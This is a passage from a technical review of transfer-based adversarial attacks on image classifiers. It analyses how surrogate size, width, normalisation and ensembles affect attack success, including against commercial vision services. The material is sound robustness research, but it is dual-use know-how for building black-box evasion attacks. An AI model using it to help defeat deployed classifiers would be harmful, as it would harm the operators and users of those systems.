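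The objection is weaker for the many studies that use FGSM or PGD, because these attacks usually use most of the permitted budget on every surrogate. Even then, a shared maximum norm doesn't guarantee equal distortion. If a perturbation changes every pixel value by 16, its root-mean-square size is 16. If it changes half of them by 16 and the other half by 4, its root-mean-square size is 11.7, although the maximum norm is 16 in both cases.

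### Scoring the direction by itself

Maho and colleagues' score removes the length from the comparison. For each image x, they run an attack on the surrogate and keep only the direction u of the resulting change. They then measure how far the image must move along that direction before the target errs:

d = min{δ : the target misclassifies x + δu}

They scale u so that δ is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

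The distance d depends on how robust the target is, so the researchers measure two reference distances for the same target. The first is the smallest distortion found by any of four gradient-based attacks on the target itself. The second is the smallest found by any of three attacks that see only the target's predicted label, with 2,000 queries each. For CoaT-Lite-small, a small transformer, the gradient-based attacks fooled the model on half the images at a distortion of 0.19, while the label-only attacks needed 9.7.

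The score places the surrogate's average distance between the two references:

T = (d_query − d_surrogate) / (d_query − d_direct)

where each d is now an average over the test images. The paper defines T through the areas between curves of success against distortion, which comes to the same thing. Suppose the direct attack needs 0.2 on average and the query-based attack needs 10. A surrogate whose direction needs 6 scores (10 − 6) / (10 − 0.2), or 0.41. One whose direction needs 13 scores −0.31, so the attacker would have done better without it.

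The definition somewhat favours the surrogate because it assumes the attacker knows exactly how far to perturb the image. In practice, an attacker would find this distance with a few queries to the target. Still, a score of 0 is respectable, since it means the surrogate replaced nearly all of 2,000 queries.

Because the score uses averages, it is also sensitive to a few images on which the surrogate does very badly. Suppose the query-based attack needs a distortion of 10 on each of four images, and the surrogate's directions need 4, 4, 4 and 40. The surrogate's directions need less distortion on three of the four images, but their average is 13 and the surrogate's score is again −0.31.

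Some distortions are that large. On one image of a mouse, the distortion needed to fool the target was 5.6 using the best surrogate's direction, 35.9 using a randomly chosen surrogate's, and 87.8 using the worst surrogate's. On an image of a tram, with a different target, the distortions were 6.9, 33.3 and 128.7. A perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 16 has a root-mean-square size of at most 16. A test at that budget would therefore count the random and worst surrogates as equal failures on both images, whereas the larger distortion counts far more against the worst surrogate in the score. Rankings by T and by success rate can differ for this reason alone.

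### What the 48-model matrix contains

Maho and colleagues tested the 48 models, 47 from the public library Timm and one adversarially trained ResNet-50, on 100 ImageNet images that every model classified correctly. They used three attacks designed for transfer. DI resizes and pads the image at random before computing each gradient, TAIG averages gradients over a path of images, and DWP prunes some of the surrogate's weights. They showed that adversarial examples usually transfer well between related architectures, with scores near 0.7 among the MobileNetV2s and ReXNets, and then excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture.

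With a random surrogate, the average score was −0.16 for DI, −0.12 for TAIG and −0.72 for DWP. An attacker who knew the best single surrogate for each target still scored below 0.5 on average. With DI, choosing the best surrogate for each image raised the average only to 0.52, about halfway between the query-based and the direct attack.

Adversarial examples from PiT-small-distilled, a vision transformer trained partly to imitate another network, transferred well to every target. DPN68b, a convolutional network, was always a poor surrogate. It is the shallowest of the three DPNs in the study, so the small member of at least one family did badly. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the hardest target to fool, and ordinary ResNets were fairly easy.

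The best surrogate for the tram image was also a distilled model, a version of ResNet-50. Two examples are too few to show that distillation makes a good surrogate, but the idea is worth testing because distillation changes how a model is trained without changing its size. Hwang and colleagues could not have detected such an effect, since they excluded distilled models from their 69 models.

Maho and colleagues publish the scores as a coloured matrix and don't relate them to accuracy or parameter count. The matrix has 2,304 cells, but a surrogate's accuracy is the same in every cell of its row, so any correlation between accuracy and transfer would be based on at most 48 independent accuracy values. If that correlation were 0.3, treating all 2,304 cells as independent would give a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.34. With 48 models, the interval would be 0.02 to 0.54. If the members of a family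 are so alike that each of the 15 architectures counts only once, it would be −0.25 to 0.70, which includes zero.

The choice of images also limits the matrix. As in Wu and colleagues' experiments, it includes only images that every model classifies correctly, and one of the models here is an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with low accuracy. A surrogate's ranking could be different on harder images.

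### Does a large budget measure transfer at all?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, also object to the usual success rate, because an untargeted attack at a budget of 16 may succeed by spoiling the image for every model, even if the surrogate and target share no weakness. They recommend a budget of 4 as the main test, on images that all the models classify correctly. They suggest targeted attacks at a budget of 16 as a second test, because general damage to the image is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label.

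Their experiments concern defended systems, but the argument also applies to ordinary surrogates. General damage would make surrogates look more alike than they are. Suppose it fools a target on 10% of images, independently of any shared weakness, and that two surrogates would otherwise succeed 50% and 20% of the time. The measured rates would then be 55% and 28%, and the ratio between them would fall from 2.5 to about 2.

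The surrogates would keep the same order in this example because their perturbations caused equal damage. The order could change if one surrogate's perturbations were coarser or more visible than another's. As a simple control, a tester could add each perturbation to an image it wasn't made for. The errors that still occurred would measure the general damage from that surrogate's perturbations, and the tester could report them beside the transfer rate.

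Of the studies in the table, only Hwang and colleagues used a single moderate perturbation budget of 8. Maho and colleagues put no limit on distortion, so the score for their worst surrogates probably reflects how much arbitrary noise the target can tolerate.

With a small budget, however, fewer attacks succeed, so differences between surrogates shrink in absolute terms and take more images to detect. For targeted attacks at a budget of 4, Wang and colleagues report success rates of nearly 0% for most methods, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

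### How pooling creates a link with size

When transfer falls as parameter count rises across models from several families, the cause could be size, or it could be one family whose models happen to be large and produce examples that transfer poorly. Wu and colleagues' table of six ImageNet models reports results for five-step IGSM at a budget of 15 and is small enough to check by hand. The last column below averages each surrogate's success rate over the four targets from the other two families. The parameter counts follow from each design's layer dimensions.

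| Surrogate | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Mean success on other families (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 11.7 | 48.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 101 | 44.5 | 42.9 |
| VGG-13 | 13 | 133.1 | 16.3 |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 138.4 | 16.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 121 | 8.0 | 57.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 161 | 28.7 | 55.7 |

The correlation between parameter count and mean success is −0.98, but this is largely due to the two VGGs, which have about three times as many parameters as any other model in the table and less than half the success rate. Without them the correlation is −0.65. With only four models left, the 95% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.83, so the data don't show whether smaller models make better surrogates.

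Measuring size by number of layers instead of parameters changes its correlation with mean success from negative to positive (0.76), because the VGGs have both the fewest layers and the most parameters of the networks in the table. The same six models and attacks would therefore support both choosing a surrogate with few parameters and choosing a deep one.

Size made much less difference within families. The larger ResNet did 5.8 points worse than the smaller one, the larger DenseNet did 2.1 points worse, and the larger VGG did half a point better. The line through all six models predicts losses of about 10, 6 and 2 points for these pairs, so it overestimates the effect of size in every family.

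The correlation with accuracy also depends heavily on one surrogate. Su and colleagues list an accuracy of 71.5% for VGG-16, 74.9% for DenseNet-121, 77.6% for DenseNet-161 and 77.0% for a revised version of ResNet-101. Wu and colleagues may have used different weights, but the differences in accuracy should be small. Over these four models, accuracy and mean success have a correlation of 0.79, but dropping VGG-16 changes it to −0.43. Neither coefficient means much with so few models.

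The averages in the table are not strictly comparable, because each family attacked different targets. For example, the ResNets and DenseNets attacked the VGGs, but the VGGs did not attack each other. Comparing two families only on the targets they share removes this difference. Against the two DenseNets, ResNet-18 averaged 42.5% and ResNet-101 averaged 45.1%, while the VGGs averaged 13.8% and 15.0%. Against the two ResNets, the DenseNets averaged 57.3% and 55.5%, while the VGGs averaged 18.8% and 18.6%. In this experiment, the VGGs were therefore weaker surrogates even on shared targets, but ResNet-18's lead over ResNet-101 again depends on the VGG targets.

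A better analysis would compute the correlation within families, by subtracting the family's average from each model's size and transfer rate and correlating the remainders. This removes differences between families. Six models from three families are too few for this, but Maho and colleagues' set includes at least three models for all but one of its architectures. The tester would have to leave out models that differ from the rest of their family in training as well as size, such as the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

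### Are VGGs good or bad surrogates?

In Su and colleagues' study, the two VGGs have more parameters than any of the other 16 models, and they were the surrogates whose adversarial examples transferred everywhere. In Wu and colleagues' table, the VGGs again have the most parameters but are by far the weakest surrogates. Pooling the models within each set would probably link a high parameter count with good transfer in the first set, but links it with poor transfer in the second.

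*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) supports the first result. It compares eight attacks on four surrogates: two Inception networks, ResNet-152 and VGG-16. The comparison was designed to test a new attack, FIA, which disrupts the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's decision. The simplest attack compared, MIM, is a multi-step attack with momentum. The table shows average success rates in percent against three Inception targets for ResNet-152 and VGG-16, the two surrogates unrelated to those targets.

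| Attack | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| MIM | 50.4 | 78.7 |
| DIM | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| FIA | 81.4 | 94.5 |

VGG-16 was the better surrogate with all eight attacks against each of the three targets. Its lead varied by attack, from 28 points with MIM to 10 with DIM. But Wu and colleagues found that adversarial examples from ResNet-101 succeeded about three times as often as those from VGG-16 against the same targets.

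The attack explains part of the difference. Wu and colleagues did not use momentum for their six-model table, and momentum makes multi-step attacks transfer much better. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it raised ResNet-50's success from 17.7% to 37.4% against Inception-v3 and from 36.5% to 57.9% against VGG-16. But even if momentum doubled VGG-16's mean of 16.8%, the result would be only about 34%, whereas VGG-16 averaged 81.9% with MIM against the Inception and ResNet targets in the 2021 experiments.

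A stronger attack would also have to help VGGs much more than ResNets to reverse their order. Gradient averaging, which produced the big improvement in Wu and colleagues' experiments, helped the two families by similar amounts.

Normalisation may explain more of the difference. Wu and colleagues used VGGs with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer during training to keep them in a steady range. The original VGG came out in 2014, before batch normalisation, and the other two studies probably used that version. The two versions have nearly the same number of parameters and the same number of convolutional layers, so neither parameter count nor depth would distinguish them.

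After training, batch normalisation only multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another, so it can't scramble the gradients by itself. Any effect on transfer would have to come from how it changed what the network learned. It makes training faster and more stable, which may lead the network to rely on finer features or may produce a rougher loss surface. None of the three studies tested either possibility.

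PyTorch distributes VGG-16 both with and without batch normalisation, so the test would be easy to run. A tester could attack both versions with and without momentum, using the same images and the same ResNet, DenseNet and Inception targets. If the attack is responsible, momentum should make both versions strong. If normalisation is responsible, the unnormalised version should be strong even without momentum. The targets could also matter, because Wu and colleagues' table did not include the Inception networks and the 2021 experiments did not include the DenseNets.

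### Random seeds and the choice of images

Each model in these comparisons is usually the result of a single training run. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, the study with 102 classifiers of one architecture, found that surrogates which differ only in their random seed transfer differently. Some of the gap between DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161, for example, could therefore come from chance in training, which using more test images does not reduce. Hwang and colleagues' results with retrained ResNet-50s also suggest that the training run matters. Adversarial examples made on one copy failed to fool another about three times in ten, even when the copies differed only in their starting weights. That figure measures how similar the copies are, but not how much they would differ as surrogates against a third model.

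Measured transfer rates also depend on the choice of images. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak and colleagues, 2021) found that different random samples of 1,000 ImageNet images could change the transfer rate between two models by up to 12.5%. But two samples of that size would normally differ by less than 5 points, since the standard error is 1.6 points when the true success rate is 50%. With the 100 images that Maho and colleagues used, the standard error would be 5 points.

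Testing two surrogates on the same images removes part of this variation, because an easy image helps both. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 120 fool the target only when surrogate A is used to perturb them, and 80 only when surrogate B is used. A's success rate is then 4 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the difference is probably real for images of this kind. If each surrogate were tested on a separate set of 1,000 images, with success rates near 50%, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the same difference would be inconclusive.

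By these standards, the large gaps between families in Wu and colleagues' table are far too big to come from the choice of images and probably too big to come from seeds. The gaps between sizes of one family are only 0.5 to 5.8 points. With 5,000 shared images, sampling error can hardly explain the largest of these, but a second training run of ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 might well give a different gap.

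## The target's own capacity

Averaging a surrogate's success over several targets hides cases where it does better than another surrogate against one target but worse against a different one. Wu and colleagues' six-model table contains two such cases, in which the larger surrogate of a family does better than the smaller one against the larger target but worse against the smaller target. A tester may therefore need to know something about the target's size before choosing the size of the surrogate.

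### Splitting a success rate into four parts

Let s_ij be the rate at which adversarial examples from surrogate i fool target j. In a table with a row for each surrogate and a column for each target, every rate is the sum of four parts:

s_ij = m + a_i + b_j + c_ij

The overall mean m is the average of the whole table. The surrogate effect a_i is how far surrogate i's average lies above or below m, and the target effect b_j is defined the same way for target j. The pair effect c_ij is what remains of the pair's table entry after subtracting m, a_i and b_j.

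The lead of surrogate 2 over surrogate 1 against target j is then

s_2j − s_1j = (a_2 − a_1) + (c_2j − c_1j)

When two surrogates are compared on the same target, the overall mean and the target effect cancel out. A target that is hard to fool lowers both transfer rates by the same amount. The difference in surrogate effects is the same for every target, so only the pair effect can make one surrogate better on some targets and worse on others, and only where it outweighs that difference.

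With two sizes of surrogate and two sizes of target, the interaction measures the pair effect in a single number. It is the larger surrogate's lead over the smaller surrogate when attacking the larger target, minus that lead when attacking the smaller target.

The fully connected MNIST networks show almost no pair effect. The surrogate without hidden layers beat the one with eight by 33.7 points against the target with two hidden layers and by 33.9 points against the target with four. The interaction is 0.2 points, too small to change which of the two surrogates did better.

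### Reversals between ResNets and DenseNets

The ImageNet models behave differently. With five-step IGSM, ResNet-101 beat ResNet-18 against DenseNet-161 (43.2% to 35.8%) but lost to it against DenseNet-121 (46.9% to 49.2%). ResNet-101's surrogate effect is 2.55 points higher than ResNet-18's, so without a pair effect it would lead by that much against both targets. The pair effect adds 4.85 points to this lead against DenseNet-161, making it 7.4 points, and subtracts 4.85 against DenseNet-121, turning it into a deficit of 2.3.

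The same pattern appears with DenseNet surrogates and ResNet targets. Adversarial examples from DenseNet-161 transferred better than those from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-101 (54.6% to 50.7%) but worse to ResNet-18 (56.3% to 63.8%). The table shows the larger surrogate's lead in percentage points, which is negative where it did worse.

| Surrogates | Attack | Lead against the smaller target | Lead against the larger target | Interaction |
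|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 over ResNet-18 | IGSM | −2.3 | 7.4 | 9.7 |
| DenseNet-161 over DenseNet-121 | IGSM | −7.5 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-101 over ResNet-18 | FGSM | −7.9 | −1.3 | 6.6 |
| DenseNet-161 over DenseNet-121 | FGSM | −3.6 | −0.6 | 3.0 |

The choice of images can't explain the two IGSM interactions. Each rate comes from 5,000 images and has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the four rates were independent, the standard error of an interaction would be about 1.4 points. The rates share the same images, but even the worst possible dependence would raise that standard error only to 2.8 points. Both interactions are more than three times as large as that.

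The changes in ranking are less certain than the interactions. ResNet-18's lead of 2.3 points against DenseNet-121 is only a little over twice its standard error of 1.0 point, and retraining either network could reverse it.

With single-step FGSM, the larger surrogate's examples transferred less well in all four comparisons. The gaps were narrow against the larger targets, at 28.7% versus 30.0% and 33.8% versus 34.4%. The interactions are smaller than with IGSM but still positive. The smaller surrogates stayed ahead even against the larger targets because their overall advantage was bigger under this attack. ResNet-18 led by 4.6 points on average, and a pair effect of 3.3 points could only narrow that lead. A tester who ran only FGSM would conclude that the smaller surrogate is better for every target.

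The six models allow four more comparisons of this type, all involving VGG-13 and VGG-16. Under IGSM, their interactions are also positive, but only one is clearly larger than sampling error. ResNet-101 trailed ResNet-18 by 16.4 points against VGG-13 and by 11.7 against VGG-16, an interaction of 4.7 points. The other three interactions are between 0.6 and 1.0 points. Small interactions are unsurprising because VGG-16 has only three more layers and 4% more parameters than VGG-13.

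A wider gap in depth between the VGGs should then produce a bigger interaction, but there is no sign of one in Wu and colleagues' 100-step attack, where ResNet-152 trailed ResNet-34 by 6.1 points against VGG-13 and by 6.2 against VGG-19. So among these convolutional networks, there is decent evidence that larger surrogates do relatively better against larger targets when examples transfer between ResNets and DenseNets, but little evidence of it elsewhere. The pattern is stronger in Naseer and colleagues' vision transformers. The mid-sized DeiT trailed the smallest one by 6.6 points against a small transformer but led it by 12.0 against a larger one, an interaction of 18.6 points.

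One possible reason is that deep networks rely on some features that shallow ones don't learn, so a deep surrogate's gradient is better aligned with a deep target's. Wu and colleagues measured alignment for only two pairs of models, neither of which tests this. Someone with the same public models could compute the cosine between the gradients for each of the four ResNet-DenseNet pairs in an afternoon. If the explanation is right, ResNet-101 should be better aligned than ResNet-18 with DenseNet-161 and less so with DenseNet-121.

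In the six-model table, the target's size is a much more consistent guide to transfer than the surrogate's. For each family, four surrogates from the other two families attacked both sizes, which gives 12 comparisons per attack. The larger target was harder to fool in all 12 under both IGSM and FGSM, with IGSM gaps ranging from 0.1 to 16.0 points. However, the larger networks in each family are usually more accurate too, so the effects of size and accuracy can't be separated in this table.

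### Narrow and wide networks

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) paired narrow and wide surrogates with narrow and wide targets on CIFAR-10. The narrow network was a ResNet, and the wide one was a copy with ten times as many filters in most layers. Both have the same depth, but the wide one has close to a hundred times as many weights, because a convolution's weight count grows with both its input and its output channels.

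They trained each network in several ways, including ordinary training on natural images and adversarial training on PGD examples recomputed as training proceeded. They then made seven-step PGD examples with a budget of 8 on one network and tested them on another that had started from different random weights.

They concluded that capacity reduces transfer. They found attacks between two wide adversarially trained networks "less successful" than attacks between two narrow ones, and a wide target usually resists transferred attacks better than a narrow one. They reported the target's accuracy under attack. The success rate in the last column below is derived from it, as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. All figures are percentages, and both networks in a row had the same kind of training.

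| Training | Surrogate | Target | Target's clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Narrow | Narrow | 92.7 | 6.6 | 92.9 |
| Ordinary | Wide | Narrow | 92.7 | 1.4 | 98.5 |
| Ordinary | Narrow | Wide | 95.2 | 10.9 | 88.6 |
| Ordinary | Wide | Wide | 95.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial | Narrow | Narrow | 79.4 | 57.7 | 27.3 |
| Adversarial | Wide | Narrow | 79.4 | 65.2 | 17.9 |
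| Adversarial | Narrow | Wide | 87.3 | 72.1 | 17.4 |
| Adversarial | Wide | Wide | 87.3 | 64.2 | 26.5 |

Converting accuracy to success rate removes most of the support for the claim about two wide networks. With adversarial training, the target kept 64.2% accuracy in the wide pair and 57.7% in the narrow pair, but the wide target also started 7.9 points higher, so the success rates are nearly the same, at 26.5% and 27.3%. With ordinary training, the claim is wrong for this attack, because the wide surrogate's examples reduced the wide target's accuracy to zero.

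A wide target resisted adversarial examples from a narrow surrogate better than a narrow target did, however the networks were trained, but it was worse at resisting those from a wide surrogate.

For the adversarially trained networks, transfer depended almost entirely on how the surrogate and target were paired. The two surrogates averaged 22.4% and 22.2%, and the two targets 22.6% and 21.9%, so neither width made a better surrogate or a harder target overall. But examples transferred about nine points better between networks of equal width than unequal width, an interaction of 18.5 points. A tester who tried only one target would therefore recommend whichever surrogate matched its width.

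With ordinary training, the interaction is again positive, at 5.8 points, but the wide surrogate did better against both targets. These success rates were so close to 100% that they could not differ much. Under FGSM, where success rates were lower, the wide surrogate led by 5.7 points against the narrow target and 14.3 against the wide one.

These results contradict the advice to choose small surrogates, at least for width and ordinary training. However, two networks of equal width here have exactly the same architecture, so the advantage of matching widths may come from the identical design. The ResNet-DenseNet comparisons don't have this weakness.

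On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues compared two pairs of naturally trained convolutional networks, one pair with twice as many filters as the other. The larger networks lost slightly less accuracy to each other's adversarial examples. The researchers also plotted the angles between the paired networks' input gradients on the same images and report that the gradients become less correlated as capacity grows. These results support their view better than the CIFAR-10 table does, but size had only a mild effect on accuracy, and both networks in each pair were again the same size.

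### Larger targets and more complex targets

Demontis and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their experiments, more complex targets were easier to fool. For each learning algorithm with gradients, the weakly regularised version had larger gradients and made more errors under attack.

In the first-order formula, the rise in the target's loss is proportional to the size of the target's own gradient, so gradient size matters mainly as a property of the target. If one target's gradient is three times as large as another's, its loss rises three times as much for any surrogate with the same alignment. On either target, the better-aligned surrogate still raises the loss more. Gradient alignment depends on both models, whereas the variability of the loss over training samples is a property of the surrogate.

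The two findings are compatible because Demontis and colleagues varied the regularisation of their neural network, while Mądry and colleagues varied the number of filters in theirs. A wide network can be smoother than a narrow one, and both groups would then expect the wide network to be the harder target.

Mądry and colleagues also explain why robustness might need capacity. A simple boundary may separate the training images but pass within the perturbation budget of many of them. A robust classifier needs a boundary that bends around the whole neighbourhood of each image. They tested this on MNIST with a two-layer convolutional network, starting with 2 and 4 filters and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest versions were accurate after ordinary training, but after adversarial training against PGD they predicted the same digit for every image. A robust function can therefore change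 little near each image and still be complicated overall, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

### Small gradients without robustness

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, measured how a network's width affects its input gradient. They trained networks with four convolutional and three fully connected layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, increasing the number of filters step by step. The median size of the gradient fell as the networks got wider, in all three norms measured. Wider networks also better withstood direct FGSM and PGD attacks on images they had classified correctly.

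This fits the account so far, but the wider networks were no more robust than narrower ones to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the network's raw class scores to search for a small change to the input. Sun and colleagues concluded that extra capacity brings no real robustness.

A network's gradient can shrink without its decision boundary moving. Suppose a two-class network has the loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the right class's raw score minus the wrong one's. The loss falls as m grows, at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.12 at m = 2. If all the scores are multiplied by 5, m becomes 10 and the rate drops to 0.000045. Although the scores now change five times as fast with the pixels, the input gradient is about 500 times smaller. The boundary is still where m equals zero, so the smallest change to the input that fools the network is the same.

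That example cannot fully explain the results of Sun and colleagues. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a smaller gradient stops them only if the computer rounds its entries to zero. Sun and colleagues leave the difference between the attacks as an open problem. The comparison is also uneven because their Carlini-Wagner attack limits the Euclidean norm and, in its usual form, has no fixed budget. It can therefore fool a robust network by changing the image more, which the success rate doesn't measure.

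A transferred attack never uses the target's gradients, so it gets around any protection that comes only from small or misleading gradients rather than from a distant decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' wide, ordinarily trained network may be an example. Direct seven-step PGD left it with 4.1% accuracy, while examples from an independently trained copy left it with 0.0%. With FGSM the gap was wider, with 32.7% accuracy under the direct attack and 21.3% under the transferred one. For the narrow network, the direct attack was stronger, as is normal, with 27.5% accuracy under direct FGSM and 32.9% under examples from its copy.

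An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the wide network's own gradients were evidently a poor guide for these attacks. Its apparent robustness to direct FGSM (32.7%, against 27.5% for the narrow network) is therefore weak evidence of how well it withstands transferred examples. Sun and colleagues tested only direct attacks, so the same caution applies to their result on width.

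### Accuracy and vulnerability in commercial services

If larger targets resist transfer because they are more accurate, accuracy should predict which targets are hard to fool. Mao and colleagues found that the four commercial services ranked differently by accuracy than by vulnerability. The table shows each service's average rate, in percent, over all the ResNet surrogates and attacks.

| Service | Objects misclassified | Objects matched to the surrogate's wrong class | Female faces labelled male | Male faces labelled female |
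|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The targets rank differently from column to column. Alibaba's service was the least likely to misclassify an object but one of the two most likely to give the surrogate's wrong label. Baidu's had a high misclassification rate but was the least likely to give the surrogate's wrong label. A target's vulnerability depends on what counts as a success, so one number for each target may not be enough, even without considering the surrogate.

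The comparison is only weak evidence that a target's accuracy doesn't predict its vulnerability, because the services' accuracies on unmodified images varied little. Mao and colleagues also had to use different confidence thresholds (50% for Google and AWS, 10% for Alibaba and Baidu), and they discourage readers from ranking the services by these results. The companies don't publish the size of their models, so the comparison can't test whether size predicts vulnerability better.

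Mao and colleagues' regression can't detect a pair effect either, because it estimates a single effect of surrogate depth for all four services. Adding six terms would let that effect differ between services, and the 648 results are enough to estimate them.

### Small surrogates against sixteen targets

*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, has the widest range of target sizes of any controlled study in this report. Its eight surrogates are standard and adversarially trained versions of DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and the vision transformer ViT-Tiny, with 3.5 to 8.1 million parameters. Its sixteen targets are standard and adversarially trained versions of eight architectures, most of which are much larger than the surrogates.

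The attack, MIG, combines momentum with integrated gradients. It averages the surrogate's gradient over 20 brightness levels between a black image and the photograph, then weights each pixel's average by the pixel's brightness. The researchers attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16 and reported each target's remaining accuracy.

They draw no conclusion about target size, but their full results allow one. The table shows success rates, converted from remaining accuracy as before and averaged over the four surrogates with the same kind of training as the target. The clean accuracy is that of the standard version.

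| Target | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Success, standard training (%) | Success, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.5 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 83.8 |
| DenseNet-201 | 20.2 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.4 | 72.8 | 66.7 | 80.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 60.7 | 78.5 |
| ViT-Base | 86.6 | 83.8 | 43.0 | 76.2 |
| ResNet-RS-152 | 86.8 | 80.6 | 56.0 | 78.2 |
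| NASNet-Large | 88.9 | 80.6 | 56.6 | 79.7 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 119.0 | 84.4 | 38.9 | 79.0 |

With standard training, larger targets were much harder to fool. Across the eight targets, attack success has a correlation of −0.92 with parameter count and −0.95 with clean accuracy. Because the larger targets are also more accurate, these eight models can't show which property matters. They also have eight different designs and different training recipes, so the pooling problem applies to targets too.

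The target's size made almost no difference after adversarial training. Success ranged from 76.2% to 83.8% across the same eight architectures, compared with 38.9% to 75.5% for their standard versions. When the surrogates were standard and the targets adversarially trained, success was between about 22% and 30%, and the smallest and largest targets differed by no more than about a percentage point. The advantage of large targets in the standard column is therefore not fixed by their architecture.

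In the table of individual pairs, the order of the standard surrogates also changes with the target. EfficientNet-B0 was the best of the four against six of the eight standard targets, but DenseNet-121 did better against DenseNet-201, and ViT-Tiny did better against ViT-Base. Both exceptions pair models from the same family, so they seem to come from related designs and give no information about size.

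The table doesn't show whether a larger surrogate would have done better, because each surrogate family appears at only one size. For example, DenseNet-121's examples left the standard EfficientNetV2-L with 46.9% accuracy. DenseNet-201's examples might have left it with 40% or 55%, and either result would be consistent with the table. If larger surrogates do better against larger targets, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, a design that pairs small surrogates mainly with large targets would also tend to understate what an attacker could achieve.

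No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fully crossed surrogate size with target size. Such an experiment would need no new training, because the project's 36 architectures already include larger DenseNets, EfficientNets and vision transformers. It could use DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201 as surrogates for the same attack on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, then repeat the comparison with other families. With 2,000 images, the standard error of the interaction between surrogate size and target size would be around 2.2 points, small enough to detect an interaction as large as Wu and colleagues' figures imply.

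## Using several surrogates, and selecting them by measurement

A tester who doesn't know whether a small or a large surrogate suits the target need not bet on one. An ensemble attack computes a single adversarial image on several surrogates at once, usually by following the gradient of their average loss:

L(x) = (1/N) · [ℓ₁(x) + … + ℓ_N(x)]

Here N is the number of surrogates and ℓᵢ(x) is surrogate i's loss on the altered image x. The tester can also measure how well each candidate suits the target and keep only the best. If either approach works well enough, a surrogate's accuracy and size matter much less. For ensembles, that depends on whether using many surrogates can make up for weak ones.

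### A bound for ensemble attacks

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat the surrogates as a sample from all the classifiers that training could have produced. The ideal adversarial image would raise the average loss over that whole population as far as the budget allows. The attacker can only maximise the average over the N surrogates at hand, so the resulting image usually falls short of the ideal one. Yao and colleagues call the shortfall the transferability error and show that, with high probability,

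transferability error ≤ 4R + D

The term D grows with the statistical dependence between the surrogates' weights and shrinks as N grows. R is the complexity term:

R = E[ max over x of (1/N) · (σ₁ℓ₁(x) + … + σ_Nℓ_N(x)) ]

Each σ is +1 or −1 at random, and E averages over these random signs, which split the surrogates into two groups. R is large if, for almost every split, there is an image on which the first group does very badly and the second does well. The surrogates then have many separate weaknesses, and an attack can succeed against the ensemble by exploiting faults that the target lacks.

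Suppose the loss is 1 when an image fools a surrogate and 0 otherwise. If, for every subset of the surrogates, some image fools exactly that subset, R is 0.5 for any number of surrogates. If every image fools either all of them or none, R is 0.25 for two surrogates, 0.19 for four and about 0.10 for 16. Sixteen copies of one network would also have an R of about 0.10, although attacking them is no better than attacking one. D accounts for that case because it grows without limit as the surrogates become copies of each other.

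Based on the bound, Yao and colleagues recommend using more surrogates, making them more diverse, and choosing less complex ones when the attack overfits. For fully connected networks, they derive a cap on R that rises with the number of layers and the size of the weights. Weight decay can therefore lower the cap without removing parameters, so "less complex" here is closer to Demontis and colleagues' regularised classifiers than to small networks.

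### The 54-model experiments

Yao and colleagues tested their account on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They used six small architectures: fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers, and convolutional networks with one to three convolutional layers. They trained each architecture with every combination of three kinds of data transformation and three strengths of weight decay (0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01), giving 54 models. They attacked a ResNet-18 target using MIM, the multi-step method with momentum.

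On all three datasets, transfer success rose as the ensemble grew to as many as 18 models. However, the convolutional networks were added after the fully connected ones and were more like the ResNet-18 target, so the rise can't be attributed to the number of models alone.

The comparison of three weight decay strengths bears on capacity, but its evidence is weaker than the recommendation implies. Yao and colleagues draw no general conclusion about whether stronger weight decay raised the success rate, and concentrate instead on how much the surrogates' predictions disagree. Their theory suggests that simpler surrogates may be less diverse, in which case the second and third recommendations would conflict. Yet late in the attack, the strongly regularised ensembles sometimes disagreed more than the others. The researchers take this as a sign of the trade-off, but lower complexity with more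 disagreement looks more like a benefit on both counts. They also say a supplementary ImageNet experiment demonstrates that controlling complexity improves transfer.

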